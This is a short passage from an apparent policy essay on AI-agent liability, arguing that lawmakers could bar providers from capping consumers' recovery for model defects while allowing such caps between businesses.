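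Contracts between providers and consumers may need stricter rules. Two businesses can bargain over the risk of a defective model and buy insurance, but Ana has to accept the provider's terms to get the agent. If those terms cap what she can recover, they undo the part of the layered rule that makes the provider pay for its own failures. Lawmakers could allow these caps for businesses but forbid them for individuals who have had to compensate someone for a defect in the model. Providers would probably raise prices to cover the risk, which would spread the cost among all their customers instead of leaving it with the few whose agents went wrong.
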